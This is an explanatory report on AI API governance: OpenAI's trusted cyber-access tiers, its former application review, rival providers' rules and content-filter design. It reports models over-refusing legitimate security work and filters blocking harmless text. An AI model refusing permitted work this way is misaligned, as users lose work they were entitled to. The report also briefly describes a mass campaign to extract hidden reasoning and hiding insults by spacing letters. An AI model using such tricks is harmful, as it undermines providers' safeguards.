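OpenAI has taken customer vetting furthest in cybersecurity, where knowing the customer helps most because the text of a request often gives no clue to its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that a programmer might send to repair the code or a thief might send to attack it. A content filter that blocks the request to stop the thief also frustrates the programmer. Evidence about who is asking can help tell the two apart, though it doesn't show whose code it is.

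OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. People who proved their identity would get fewer refusals in legitimate security work, and selected teams could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI said it aimed to equip defenders first, because it expected other companies to soon offer models with similar abilities, some with open weights.

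On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it wanted objective criteria and automated identity checks because it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI probably cannot avoid this entirely, since somebody has to choose the criteria and the supported countries, and it was at first giving GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit access for customers whose data it did not retain, or who came through another company's platform, where it might know less about who was using the model and why.

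In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then named Daybreak, into two tiers. Many defenders had complained that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI recommended the first tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The second, Daybreak Red, added models trained specially for security research.

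GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scale for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

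By November 2026 OpenAI was giving each group of customers the following access:

| Models | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals |
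| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception is for Blue users inside an organisation that has Red approval. OpenAI was also working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users generally. Access to Astra's cyber functions therefore seems to have widened within about two months, although fewer refusals may not give users everything the first testers had.

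Some of the conditions address the weakness that Storm-2139 exploited. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key to sign in, so a stolen password is not enough to enter the account. Those already in the programme had to have a key by 1 October 2026. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses it has approved for the customer, so a stolen API key should be useless on a thief's own computer. Under its rules for trusted access, OpenAI also does not let approved customers extend that access to outside users or to products they sell, which in effect forbids resale.

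These checks mainly burden people without an organisation behind them. An individual must have a paid plan, buy a compatible key, be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. OpenAI won't explain the checks behind a refusal, and its support staff can't reverse one. Organisations go through a separate process and can turn to an account team. Large companies are also likelier to bring in revenue, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales for cyber defence a critical revenue stream. The security reasons may still be valid, but OpenAI both decides who counts as a trusted defender and earns money from selling to them.

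The checks have also failed because of a technical fault at OpenAI. The company found the fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, withdrew access from the individuals affected and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. It apologised and took responsibility for the error, but did not say what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or whether anyone had misused them.

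## Approving applications before launch

In 2020 a developer with an OpenAI account could experiment with GPT-3, but any application built on it had to pass an OpenAI review before going live. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended the product was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI first called this process production review, then pre-launch review and finally App Review. It dropped the requirement in November 2022.

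### What counted as going live

In the handbook *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) advised developers to study OpenAI's guidelines before investing much time in a product. OpenAI considered a product live once it served the API's output to more than five people. Colleagues counted towards the five, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of the same handbook, so even a private test with six people needed approval. A developer who launched without approval could lose the API key immediately and without warning, and OpenAI might block the account permanently.

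The rule covered more than some developers expected. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called Cents asked about using GPT-3 to format documents, with no direct user interaction, and others added similar questions. One wanted to use only the search function, which generates no text. Another planned to have GPT-3 pick out musicians' names from public comments, look them up in a database and tag each comment with the matches, so that nobody would see the model's own output. OpenAI's representative said both needed a review. The second case seems harmless, since the database would discard anything that wasn't a known musician. But a broad rule is easier to explain than one with exceptions, and the representative promised a reply within one or two business days.

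OpenAI could not easily have checked whether an unapproved application stayed within the five-user limit, since everyone using a product shares its API key. It had to rely on developers to be honest about small launches, though a large launch would have shown up in the volume of traffic.

### The pre-launch form

On its pre-launch form, OpenAI asked for the developer's contact details and LinkedIn profile, a product description of up to five lines, the product's main use and the API features it relied on. It also asked how many tokens the product would need. To help developers estimate this, OpenAI explained that $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens from Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. That is about 1.2 million words, or 12,000 fake product reviews of 100 words each, ignoring the cost of the prompts. The price alone would not have deterred many spammers, so it made sense to ask about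 volume.

The developer then had to supply a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing the product handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. A reviewer could see, for example, how a recipe generator responded when someone asked for bomb-making instructions. This test of the safeguards was easy to run but not demanding, because the developer chose the inputs and could film as many attempts as it took to get a good answer.

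Under the heading of security and risk, the developer gave the maximum number of characters an end user could enter and of tokens the model could return. OpenAI also asked for a few sample prompts, a description of the expected users and a list of safeguards. It suggested safeguards such as rate limits, content filters, human checks and a notice that a machine had written the text.

OpenAI said it would typically reply within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. By March 2021, it was requiring developers to add safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or human review before launch. Its staff also attacked applications to look for weaknesses, but OpenAI did not say how many they tested this way.

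jkane, in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, asked whether OpenAI also cared how original or compelling a product was. An OpenAI employee replied that the primary purpose was safety, and that after a refusal OpenAI tried to give feedback so that the developer could amend the product. The review had a practical use as well. It helped OpenAI plan for the computing resources a product would need at launch and as it grew, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*.

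### The tiers and the problem of open-endedness

OpenAI's use-case guidelines divided uses into those it almost always approved, those it judged case by case, and those it disallowed. Developers had to apply even for uses in the first group.

OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers, which were in the middle tier, if they accepted no more than a paragraph, defined as 150 tokens, and used its content filter to exclude text labelled unsafe. The disallowed tier included tweet and Instagram generators. An OpenAI representative told Harish, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, that it also included any product that misled end users into thinking a person had written the text. Developers did not have to name OpenAI or GPT-3, but users had to know that the content was not human-generated.

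Open-endedness was the main thing that moved a product down the tiers. OpenAI described the most worrying products as those that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". Most of the constraints it recommended counter one of these features. Requiring a person to approve each text adds friction, length limits reduce the amount of text, and restricting the product to one topic makes the prompts less arbitrary.

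A reviewer also learns less from a short demonstration when a product is open-ended. A few inputs will show most of what a product does if it only writes descriptions of furniture, but a demonstration of one that answers any question covers a tiny part of its possible uses, and the reviewer has to guess at the rest.

Numerical limits were a rough substitute for this judgement. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150-token limit applied to everything a user entered or to each API call. The developer took the reply to mean that OpenAI might approve a product that split a 600-token text into four calls. If so, the limit would have prevented very little, since software can split a text of any length.

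### Two products under the same questions

The table applies OpenAI's five questions and its video test to a tool that answers customers' questions from a firm's own manuals and returns policy, and to a chatbot that will talk with anyone about anything.

| | Question-answering tool | Open-ended chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI support this use? | Yes, almost always | No |
| How open-ended is it? | It answers only from documents the firm has chosen | It responds to any prompt |
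| How risky is it? | It may misstate a warranty or a refund period | It may give bad medical or legal advice, or encourage self-harm |
| How will the developer address misuse? | Short questions and answers, a content filter, and a refusal when the documents contain no answer | A content filter and rate limits, but no limit on topic |
| Who are the end users? | The firm's customers | Anyone, including children and people in distress |
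| What happens with an inappropriate input? | The tool finds nothing relevant and declines | The chatbot may join in |

The applications in the first column resemble GPT Answers, the sample product in Tingiris's *Exploring GPT-3* (Packt). GPT Answers used only the answers in a file that the developer supplied, so *Exploring GPT-3* places it in the tier that OpenAI almost always approved, though approval was not guaranteed. A short forum exchange, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, discusses the kind of application in the second column. The reply said that OpenAI did not allow open-ended conversational AI because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or consult it on medical and legal matters.

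The tool was less constrained than it looks. OpenAI's Answers function searched the documents for relevant passages and added them to the prompt, but GPT-3 still wrote the answer and could get it wrong. In the thread that jkane started, another developer pointed out that end users who could upload documents might submit a long text and ask for a summary, which would get around the limits on summarisers. The same software would then be almost always approvable for a customer that supplied the documents itself, but questionable for one that let end users upload them.

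### Developers' complaints

The developer who raised this loophole found it hard to tell whether products in the grey area were likely to pass or almost certain to fail. jkane wanted OpenAI to publish examples of successful requests, and someone else asked for examples of refusals too. The OpenAI employee, who had recently joined to improve developers' experience of the safety process, invited suggestions and offered to answer questions. The employee also said a high-level summary of a product's design was enough.

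A more serious complaint was that the rules changed while people were building. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer wrote that OpenAI's restrictions on conversation topics seemed arbitrary and had excluded their product halfway through development. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, quoted the documentation on harms a chatbot could cause, such as wrong answers about a medical emergency, the spread of racist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm. To reduce these risks, OpenAI limited chatbots to a clear business or user purpose.

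That explained the rule but didn't help a developer who had already spent the money. The next objections were that a game character is unlikely to mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and that OpenAI banned romantic replies merely to avoid bad publicity. The first objection had some merit, since OpenAI itself advertised Lucy, a virtual-reality character that used GPT-3 to hold conversations, in March 2021. But a developer who had built a general chatbot without a content filter reported that it had produced the claim that using a racist word was not racist.

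OpenAI probably couldn't have written stable rules for a technology whose uses it was still discovering. But it could have promised to apply new rules only to products started after a certain date, or given developers a provisional decision before they had built much. It did neither, so developers bore most of the losses when OpenAI changed its rules in response to what it learned.

### The rules at AI21 Labs and Cohere

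AI21 Labs competed with OpenAI partly by making access easier. In August 2021 it opened its largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, to anyone who signed up, and contrasted this with GPT-3. It limited how much text people could generate during the trial. Developers who wanted to serve production-scale traffic needed a custom model, and AI21 Labs manually reviewed every application for one.

In AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, which sets out the company's rules for customers, developers may serve live users "without any additional approval" if they follow the terms. Some of these rules depend on the size of the audience:

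- A product with more than 100 users a month must let them report harmful text, and the developer must respond to the reports.
- No product may automatically post generated text where more than 100 people might see it. A bot in a seven-person chat channel is fine, but a Twitter bot needs someone to check each post.
- The first person to see a text must not think a human wrote it, however few users the product has. A marketing writer who knows that a machine wrote the text may then publish it as their own.

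The user thresholds set by OpenAI and AI21 Labs triggered different requirements. A developer had to ask OpenAI for permission to have more than five users, while a developer using AI21's models had to add a button once an application had more than 100.

To limit open-endedness, AI21 Labs also required every prompt to contain at least 60 characters that the end user had not written. This prevented developers from passing on only what people typed, but the added text didn't have to narrow what users could ask for. For example, "You are a helpful assistant. Answer whatever the user asks you." has 63 characters. The rule would also have been hard to enforce, because AI21 Labs received the finished prompt and could not directly see who had written which part, although text that recurred in every request would have been a clue. AI21 Labs still had the rule in August 2024, with an exception for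 custom models.

Cohere's approach was at first closer to OpenAI's. An early version of its rules, the *Usage Guidelines*, required every developer to describe their intended use and get Cohere's approval. The disallowed uses included political manipulation, automated posting on social media and products that hid the use of automation. Developers had to report apparent violations within 24 hours. They could attack the API to test it, as long as they disclosed any text that broke the rules. By September 2022, customers who accepted Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) also agreed to follow these guidelines and the published descriptions of its models.

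Cohere later stopped requiring approval for every application. It gave everyone a free trial key with a low rate limit, and under Cohere's *Going Live*, a developer who wants a production key accepts the terms and states whether the product involves a sensitive use. If the developer says no, the key works immediately. If the developer says yes, Cohere may keep the trial limit in place until its safety team approves the use, which it promises to do within 72 business hours. The developer can keep testing the product within that limit while waiting. A dishonest developer can avoid the review by answering no, so Cohere still needs another way to detect undeclared sensitive uses.

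### How OpenAI dismantled the review

The changelog that OpenAI keeps with its usage policy shows that it spent 2021 refining the review and 2022 removing it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Clarifies that OpenAI does not permit tweet and Instagram generators |
| 12 March 2021 | Adds detailed requirements for case-by-case uses |
| 4 August 2021 | Adds information on generating computer code |
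| 15 November 2021 | Adds content guidelines, revises the lists of almost always approved and disallowed uses, and renames the document "Usage guidelines" |
| 19 January 2022 | Simplifies the rules for tools that write copy and articles |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganises the rules under "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | Groups applications into categories, with requirements for each |
| 25 October 2022 | Lets developers launch without waiting for approval, and moves to an "outcomes-based approach" |
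| 9 November 2022 | Ends registration of applications |
| 15 February 2023 | Merges the use-case and content policies, and adds guidance for high-risk industries |
| 10 January 2024 | Adds guidance for particular services |
| 29 January 2025 | Clarifies prohibitions under applicable law |
| 29 October 2025 | Creates one set of policies for all products |
| 21 October 2026 | Adds approval rules for intermediaries and for national security and law enforcement, and clarifies the rules on training other models, protecting minors and high-stakes uses |

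When OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021, it kept its review of applications but said it expected to keep streamlining the process. At the same time, it prohibited some kinds of content, including adult content, because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable examples.

From 25 October 2022, a developer could launch as soon as they had submitted the form. By then OpenAI asked for much less on it: a two-sentence description, an informal video of the main features and a confirmation that the product followed the rules. It no longer asked developers to film an inappropriate input. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers welcomed the speed, and one recalled long delays under the old system despite the promise of two business days. But they also saw that a developer who misunderstood the rules might now spend months on a product and release it before OpenAI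 blocked it. Under the old system, OpenAI would have refused it before launch.

This arrangement lasted 15 days. On 9 November OpenAI stopped asking developers to register at all, five months after the *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* listed application approval as one possible way to enforce usage rules. Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of roughly the kind it had refused to let customers build. However, OpenAI could supervise and alter its own product directly.

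### Why the review ended

OpenAI explained twice why it had stopped reviewing applications. In a notice that a developer copied into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it predicted that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". In March 2023 a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* presented the end of review as new, although according to the changelog review had ended nearly four months earlier. The article gave no figures for the approval rate or the improvement in monitoring.

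The review may have prevented misuse even if OpenAI approved most applications. OpenAI published its guidelines, so many developers with a disallowed idea presumably never applied, and others changed their products after a first refusal. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), Peter Welinder of OpenAI said that the rate of misuse it had identified was "really, really low". OpenAI was still reviewing every product at the time, so the low rate is also hard to interpret. It might mean that few people wanted to misuse GPT-3, that the review had kept out those who did, or that OpenAI was missing most of the misuse.

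The argument from monitoring is better, at least against deliberate abuse. Someone planning to send spam could describe a harmless product, film it and change it after approval, but the traffic would reveal what the product was doing. The spokesperson also said that developers had been waiting for approval of an "idea in concept", which suggests that the reviewers often had little to assess. But better monitoring doesn't replace review as a protection against carelessness. Review can lead an honest developer to add a filter or a human check before anyone gets hurt, whereas monitoring usually finds the omission through its consequences. OpenAI could have kept a short review for the riskiest categories alongside its monitoring, as Cohere did.

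The volume of applications is a plausible reason for ending the review, but the evidence is indirect. TechCrunch observed that an automated system would reduce the work of OpenAI's reviewers and let the company accept more applications while it was under pressure to make a profit. In the API's first nine months, developers had built about 300 applications on GPT-3, or roughly three every two working days. A small team could have handled that number even if it had rejected another 300. The long delays that developers remembered suggest that the number later grew. ChatGPT can't have caused the backlog, since it came out after the review had ended, and OpenAI did not offer the model behind it through the API until March 2023. OpenAI may have expected many new customers, but it didn't say so.

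Competition is a reasonable guess at OpenAI's motive, though OpenAI did not mention it in either statement. Developers could already launch on AI21's models with less paperwork, and each day spent waiting for approval gave them a reason to do so. OpenAI cited only friction and better monitoring, the two motives a company would naturally prefer to give.

### The selective return of approval

After 2022, developers had to decide for themselves whether their products complied with OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI did not check them before launch. OpenAI still had rules about product design and added more in January 2024. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) noted that products built on OpenAI's models were not allowed to ask end users for sensitive identifiers or act on their behalf without authorisation.

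Some of OpenAI's business partners continued to apply the old test. The software company Databricks gives its customers access to OpenAI's models. Its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* makes them responsible for keeping any chat product "grounded or topical", so that people cannot ask the model unrestricted general questions. If outsiders can use the product, the customer must verify their identity with a second factor or log a user ID or IP address for each user. These conditions closely resemble what OpenAI's reviewers looked for in 2020, but the customer now does the checking.

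OpenAI first reintroduced review for products that appear inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* invited developers to submit apps for approval and described the strongest as "tightly scoped". This review is more like a shop deciding what to stock than a condition for using the API. It could also be slow. One developer in *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?* applied in December 2025 and received a rejection on 2 March 2026.

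The policy that OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 reintroduces prior approval for two groups of API users from 20 November. One group is intermediaries, which, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), include model routers, which pass each request on to one of several models, and AI gateways, which connect a company's software to models from different providers. An approved intermediary must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address OpenAI's concerns and enforce the rules consistently across its services. In effect, OpenAI is delegating some of the work of policing misuse to companies that can see individual users where OpenAI may see only one large account.

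The distinction between intermediaries and ordinary applications, which remain exempt, resembles the one OpenAI drew in 2020 between open-ended and constrained products, because a router passes on almost anything its users type. A general chatbot built by a customer is hard to classify because it is an application with its own features but may give users almost as much freedom as a router does. OpenAI will presumably have to decide such cases one at a time.

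Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) connects the new policy to a campaign that OpenAI disclosed three weeks earlier. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests designed to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning, probably as training material for another model. Accounts averaged fewer than four requests each, so no single one would have stood out much. The campaign helps explain why OpenAI now explicitly bans extracting such reasoning, but OpenAI said the rule on intermediaries was meant to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models.

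Customers who want to use the models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement also need approval. OpenAI may grant selected partners exceptions to other rules as well, depending on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner and that use, sometimes under a written agreement. Customers in national security and law enforcement must also preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance. Other customers need human review before they automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, credit or medicine, but do not have to apply to OpenAI first.

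OpenAI argues in its principles for national security partnerships that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Yet its approval rule lets a private company make that kind of decision. OpenAI can reply that it is choosing its own customers, not setting public policy, and that a government it refuses can buy from someone else. This reply is more convincing while several companies offer models of similar quality than it would be if OpenAI were well ahead.

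## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Reviewing a product before launch can't predict what it will write for a particular person, so providers also check individual texts with content filters. A filter's classifier typically gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each kind of content it has learned to recognise. A higher score means more confidence that the text is of that kind.

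Someone has to choose a threshold for the score, such as 0.8, and decide what the software does with texts above it. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden text but also flags more harmless text. Engineers describe this trade-off with recall, the share of violations that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

### The GPT-3 content filter

OpenAI's first filter for GPT-3 was itself a language model. Sample code in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3* (robgon-art, 2021) shows how a customer's software used it. The software put the text into a prompt, added the word "Label:" and requested a single token. The model returned 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. The software could also retrieve the probability of each label, which indicated the model's confidence.

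The code accepted a 2 only if its log-probability was at least −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Otherwise it treated the 2 as a likely false alarm and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. For example, if the model gave 60% to a 2, 30% to a 1 and 10% to a 0, the code would record a 1 because 60% is below the threshold.

OpenAI required customers to "Implement the Content Filter to prevent Unsafe (CF=2) completions", according to a non-technical founder who quoted the rule in *Applying the content filter*, though the rule allowed exceptions. In *How to implement the GPT-3's Content filter in Node.js / JavaScript*, Garg told other developers that they had to run every response through the filter before releasing a product. *Content-Filter JS code* quotes documentation instructing developers to accept a 0 or a 1, so the middle label, 1, required no action.

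OpenAI could enforce this rule only partly. Calls to the filter came through its own API, so it could notice a product that generated thousands of completions and never checked one. But the customer's software handled the label, and OpenAI could not see whether that software withheld flagged text.

The filter made some odd mistakes. A developer in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names* got a 2 for a harmless list of animals. The label's log-probability of −0.35437 equals a probability of 70.16%, which is 0.04 percentage points above the 70.12% threshold, so the rule blocked the list. The first person to reply read the rule backwards and said the list was fine to show.

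*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that OpenAI's documentation warned that the content filter was still in beta and produced many false positives. OpenAI preferred these errors to missed violations. In *How does the content filter work?*, Giada asked whether the filter relied on a blacklist, sentiment analysis or human judgement. OpenAI replied only that the filter erred on the side of caution and might improve.

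### The moderation endpoint and its training

OpenAI explained much more about the filter's successor, the moderation endpoint, which it launched on 10 August 2022. An endpoint is an address in an API for one function, and this one scores text without generating any. OpenAI offered it free for checking text generated with its API, but did not support checking text from elsewhere (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*).

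*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how Markov and colleagues built the classifier. They started with a small GPT model and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks that each score one category of undesired content. Three of the categories are severe forms of others.

| Category | What counts | Share of randomly sampled API traffic | Score on public test data |
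|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Erotic content | 1.49% | 0.970 |
| Sexual, minors | Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.764 |
| Hateful | Abuse of people because of their group identity | 0.17% | 0.797 |
| Hateful, threatening | Threats or calls for violence against a group | 0.03% | 0.727 |
| Violence | Depictions of physical violence, or threats and support for it | 0.48% | 0.737 |
| Violence, graphic | Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.606 |
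| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | 0.09% | 0.807 |
| Harassment | Text that people could use to torment or annoy someone | 0.55% | 0.619 |

Markov and colleagues also defined what a filter should allow, including sex education, neutral mentions of a group, and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. They counted the sentence "I will kill you" as violence, although they acknowledged that it might be unobjectionable in fiction.

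The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that rates texts at random scores roughly the share of violations in the test set, so scores from test sets with different shares are hard to compare. Because the measure covers every threshold, a customer can't use it to work out how many mistakes to expect at the one they have chosen. Harassment had one of the lowest scores, and OpenAI left it out of the endpoint at first.

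The third column shows the main difficulty in training such a classifier. If people label 2,000 randomly chosen texts, they will probably find one threat against a group or none. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. They masked personal information in a large random sample of traffic and scored the texts with the classifier. They then selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

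To test this, they trained one classifier on texts chosen by active learning and another on texts chosen at random. Both started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For threats against groups, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category. Active learning mostly finds violations that the current classifier already scores as at least slightly suspicious, and it finds the rest only through the random part of the selection.

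Markov and colleagues also used GPT-3 to write examples of rare content. In one prompt, they requested a forum post about self-harm, told by a friend in their early teens, that included a given word and some writing errors. But adding a lot of generated text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

Real traffic was much harder to do without. The following scores come from a test on OpenAI's own traffic, with each row adding to the training data in the row above:

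| Training data | Hateful | Self-harm | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.258 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.326 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from API traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.453 |

Markov and colleagues explain that prompts to the API were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets, and often contained worked examples. They tried a training method meant to reduce a classifier's reliance on differences between the two sources. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when they had only public data, but from 0.621 to 0.632 once they had labelled API traffic.

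Hosting a model thus gives the provider data for improving its filter that a developer who publishes weights doesn't automatically receive. The filter then depends on reading customers' text. OpenAI said it had consent from the customers whose data it used and let others opt out. Its 2023 decision to stop training on API data by default presumably left it with less data for the filter.

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring online comments. Their classifier scored higher on hateful text in their own test set (0.797 to 0.691), while Perspective scored higher on Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments (0.977 to 0.930). Each classifier had an advantage when the test used the definitions it was built for, so a customer with different rules can't assume that either published score applies to its product.

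### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, most of the outputs a filter flags are acceptable, just as most of the applicants an identity check flags are honest when dishonest applicants are rare. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000,000 outputs and 0.5% of them violate the provider's policy. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would flag 4,500 violations and 19,900 acceptable outputs.

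| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless outputs | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flags, or about 18%, are correct. The filter wrongly flags a small fraction of the harmless outputs, but there are 199 times as many harmless outputs as violations. If 5% of the outputs violated the policy, about 70% of the same filter's flags would be correct. If the rate were 0.09%, as it was for self-harm in Markov and colleagues' random sample, about 4% of the flags would be correct.

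The provider can raise the threshold. Suppose the filter then catches only 70% of violations but wrongly flags just 0.2% of harmless outputs. Of its 5,490 flags, 3,500, or 64%, are right, but it misses 1,500 violations instead of 500. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed violation does and what happens after a flag. If the product just generates another answer, the 19,900 false alarms at the lower threshold are a small nuisance. If a person has to read every flagged text for 30 seconds, the lower threshold creates about 200 hours of work, most of it spent on harmless text. If the provider closed an account after one flag at that threshold, it would usually be punishing an innocent user.

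### Choosing where to filter and what to do

A provider can run the filter itself or leave it to customers. Microsoft builds filtering into Azure OpenAI and by default blocks any prompt or completion that exceeds a severity threshold, returning an error that names the category. OpenAI now offers its moderation endpoint as an option. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows developers to build their own filter instead, although OpenAI also applies separate safety classifiers.

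A filter run by the provider works even if the customer is careless or dishonest. But the customer knows more about its audience and can see what its product does with the text. The customer may still filter badly. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* admits that the text-adventure game responded badly to abuse in 2021.

Checking the prompt is cheaper than checking the completion, because a blocked prompt never reaches the main model. It is also less accurate, since a dangerous question may get a safe answer. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which tested several filters, warns that checking only prompts may therefore cause many unnecessary refusals. Checking the completion avoids that problem, but the customer must pay for text it may throw away and wait for the result. OpenAI returns moderation scores only once the whole answer is available. Most chatbots display their answers word by word, so the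 end user may have read a harmful passage before the score arrives.

*SimpleSafetyTests* concerns dangerous requests, but ordinary documents can also trigger an input filter. In *MedAlign* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 questions about patients' records through Azure. The filter rejected one request because of a note that a baby "pushes out the nipple with her tongue" while feeding. The filter left 44 questions unanswered for at least one version of GPT-4, while 259 caused no such error. One version read each record in several pieces, so it could lose a blocked piece and still answer from the others.

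When a filter flags text, the software can block it, generate a new response, warn the end user or send the text to a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a 2026 study in which researchers ran every response through OpenAI's classifier before a participant could see it. If the classifier flagged a response, they generated others until one passed. Participants also had a button for reporting content, which nobody used.

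Generating a new answer after the filter blocks one works well if the violation was a fluke, but less well if the prompt nearly always produces violations, because each attempt gives the filter another chance to miss one. If a filter catches 90% of violations and its misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten violating answers gets through. Limiting the number of attempts avoids much of this risk.

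OpenAI advises customers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. A model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. The University of Chicago describes a study that recommended warnings instead of blocks where possible, along with clearer explanations and a way to appeal. A warning suits a novelist whose murder scene is flagged as violent, but would do little to stop someone who wants to publish threats.

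Providers also have to decide whether every customer gets the same threshold. With Google's *Safety settings*, Gemini API customers can set a threshold for each category, and Azure's filters are adjustable too. A children's reading app might block anything with even a low chance of being sexual, while a hospital would need to allow much more discussion of anatomy. A single standard is easier to explain and harder for a customer to weaken, but it will be too strict for some products and too loose for others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead varies its filters by users' conduct. According to its *Our approach to user safety*, it may temporarily make them more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules.

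### Uneven errors

The total number of false alarms also does not show who receives them. An early version of OpenAI's classifier gave the bare phrase "black women." a high score for hate. Markov and colleagues traced a similar error with "all immigrants." to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful, so the classifier had learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate. *A survey on GPT-3* reports that GPT-3's filter labelled a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" unsafe, apparently the same kind of mistake.

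To reduce this bias, Markov and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The pairs were meant to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. These were the 69,000 synthetic examples that raised the score for hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551. Some bias remained: the word "gay" could still make the classifier rate a text as more hateful, and "her" could make it rate a text as more sexual.

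Such errors can silence the people a filter is supposed to protect, since members of a group mention it more often than others do. They can also affect the main model. OpenAI had used its in-house classifiers to remove unwanted text from training data, and acknowledged in March 2022 that this kind of filtering could introduce harmful biases. Markov and colleagues illustrate the bias with examples but don't give false-alarm rates for each group, so it is hard to say how much the remedy helped any of them.

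Language causes other errors. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin reported that the GPT-3 filter had flagged harmless Romanian text, and noted that the Romanian word for "how" is spelled like an English sexual term. Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were non-English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on other languages. They also found that it handled unusual spelling poorly, so putting spaces between the letters of an English insult could sometimes hide it.

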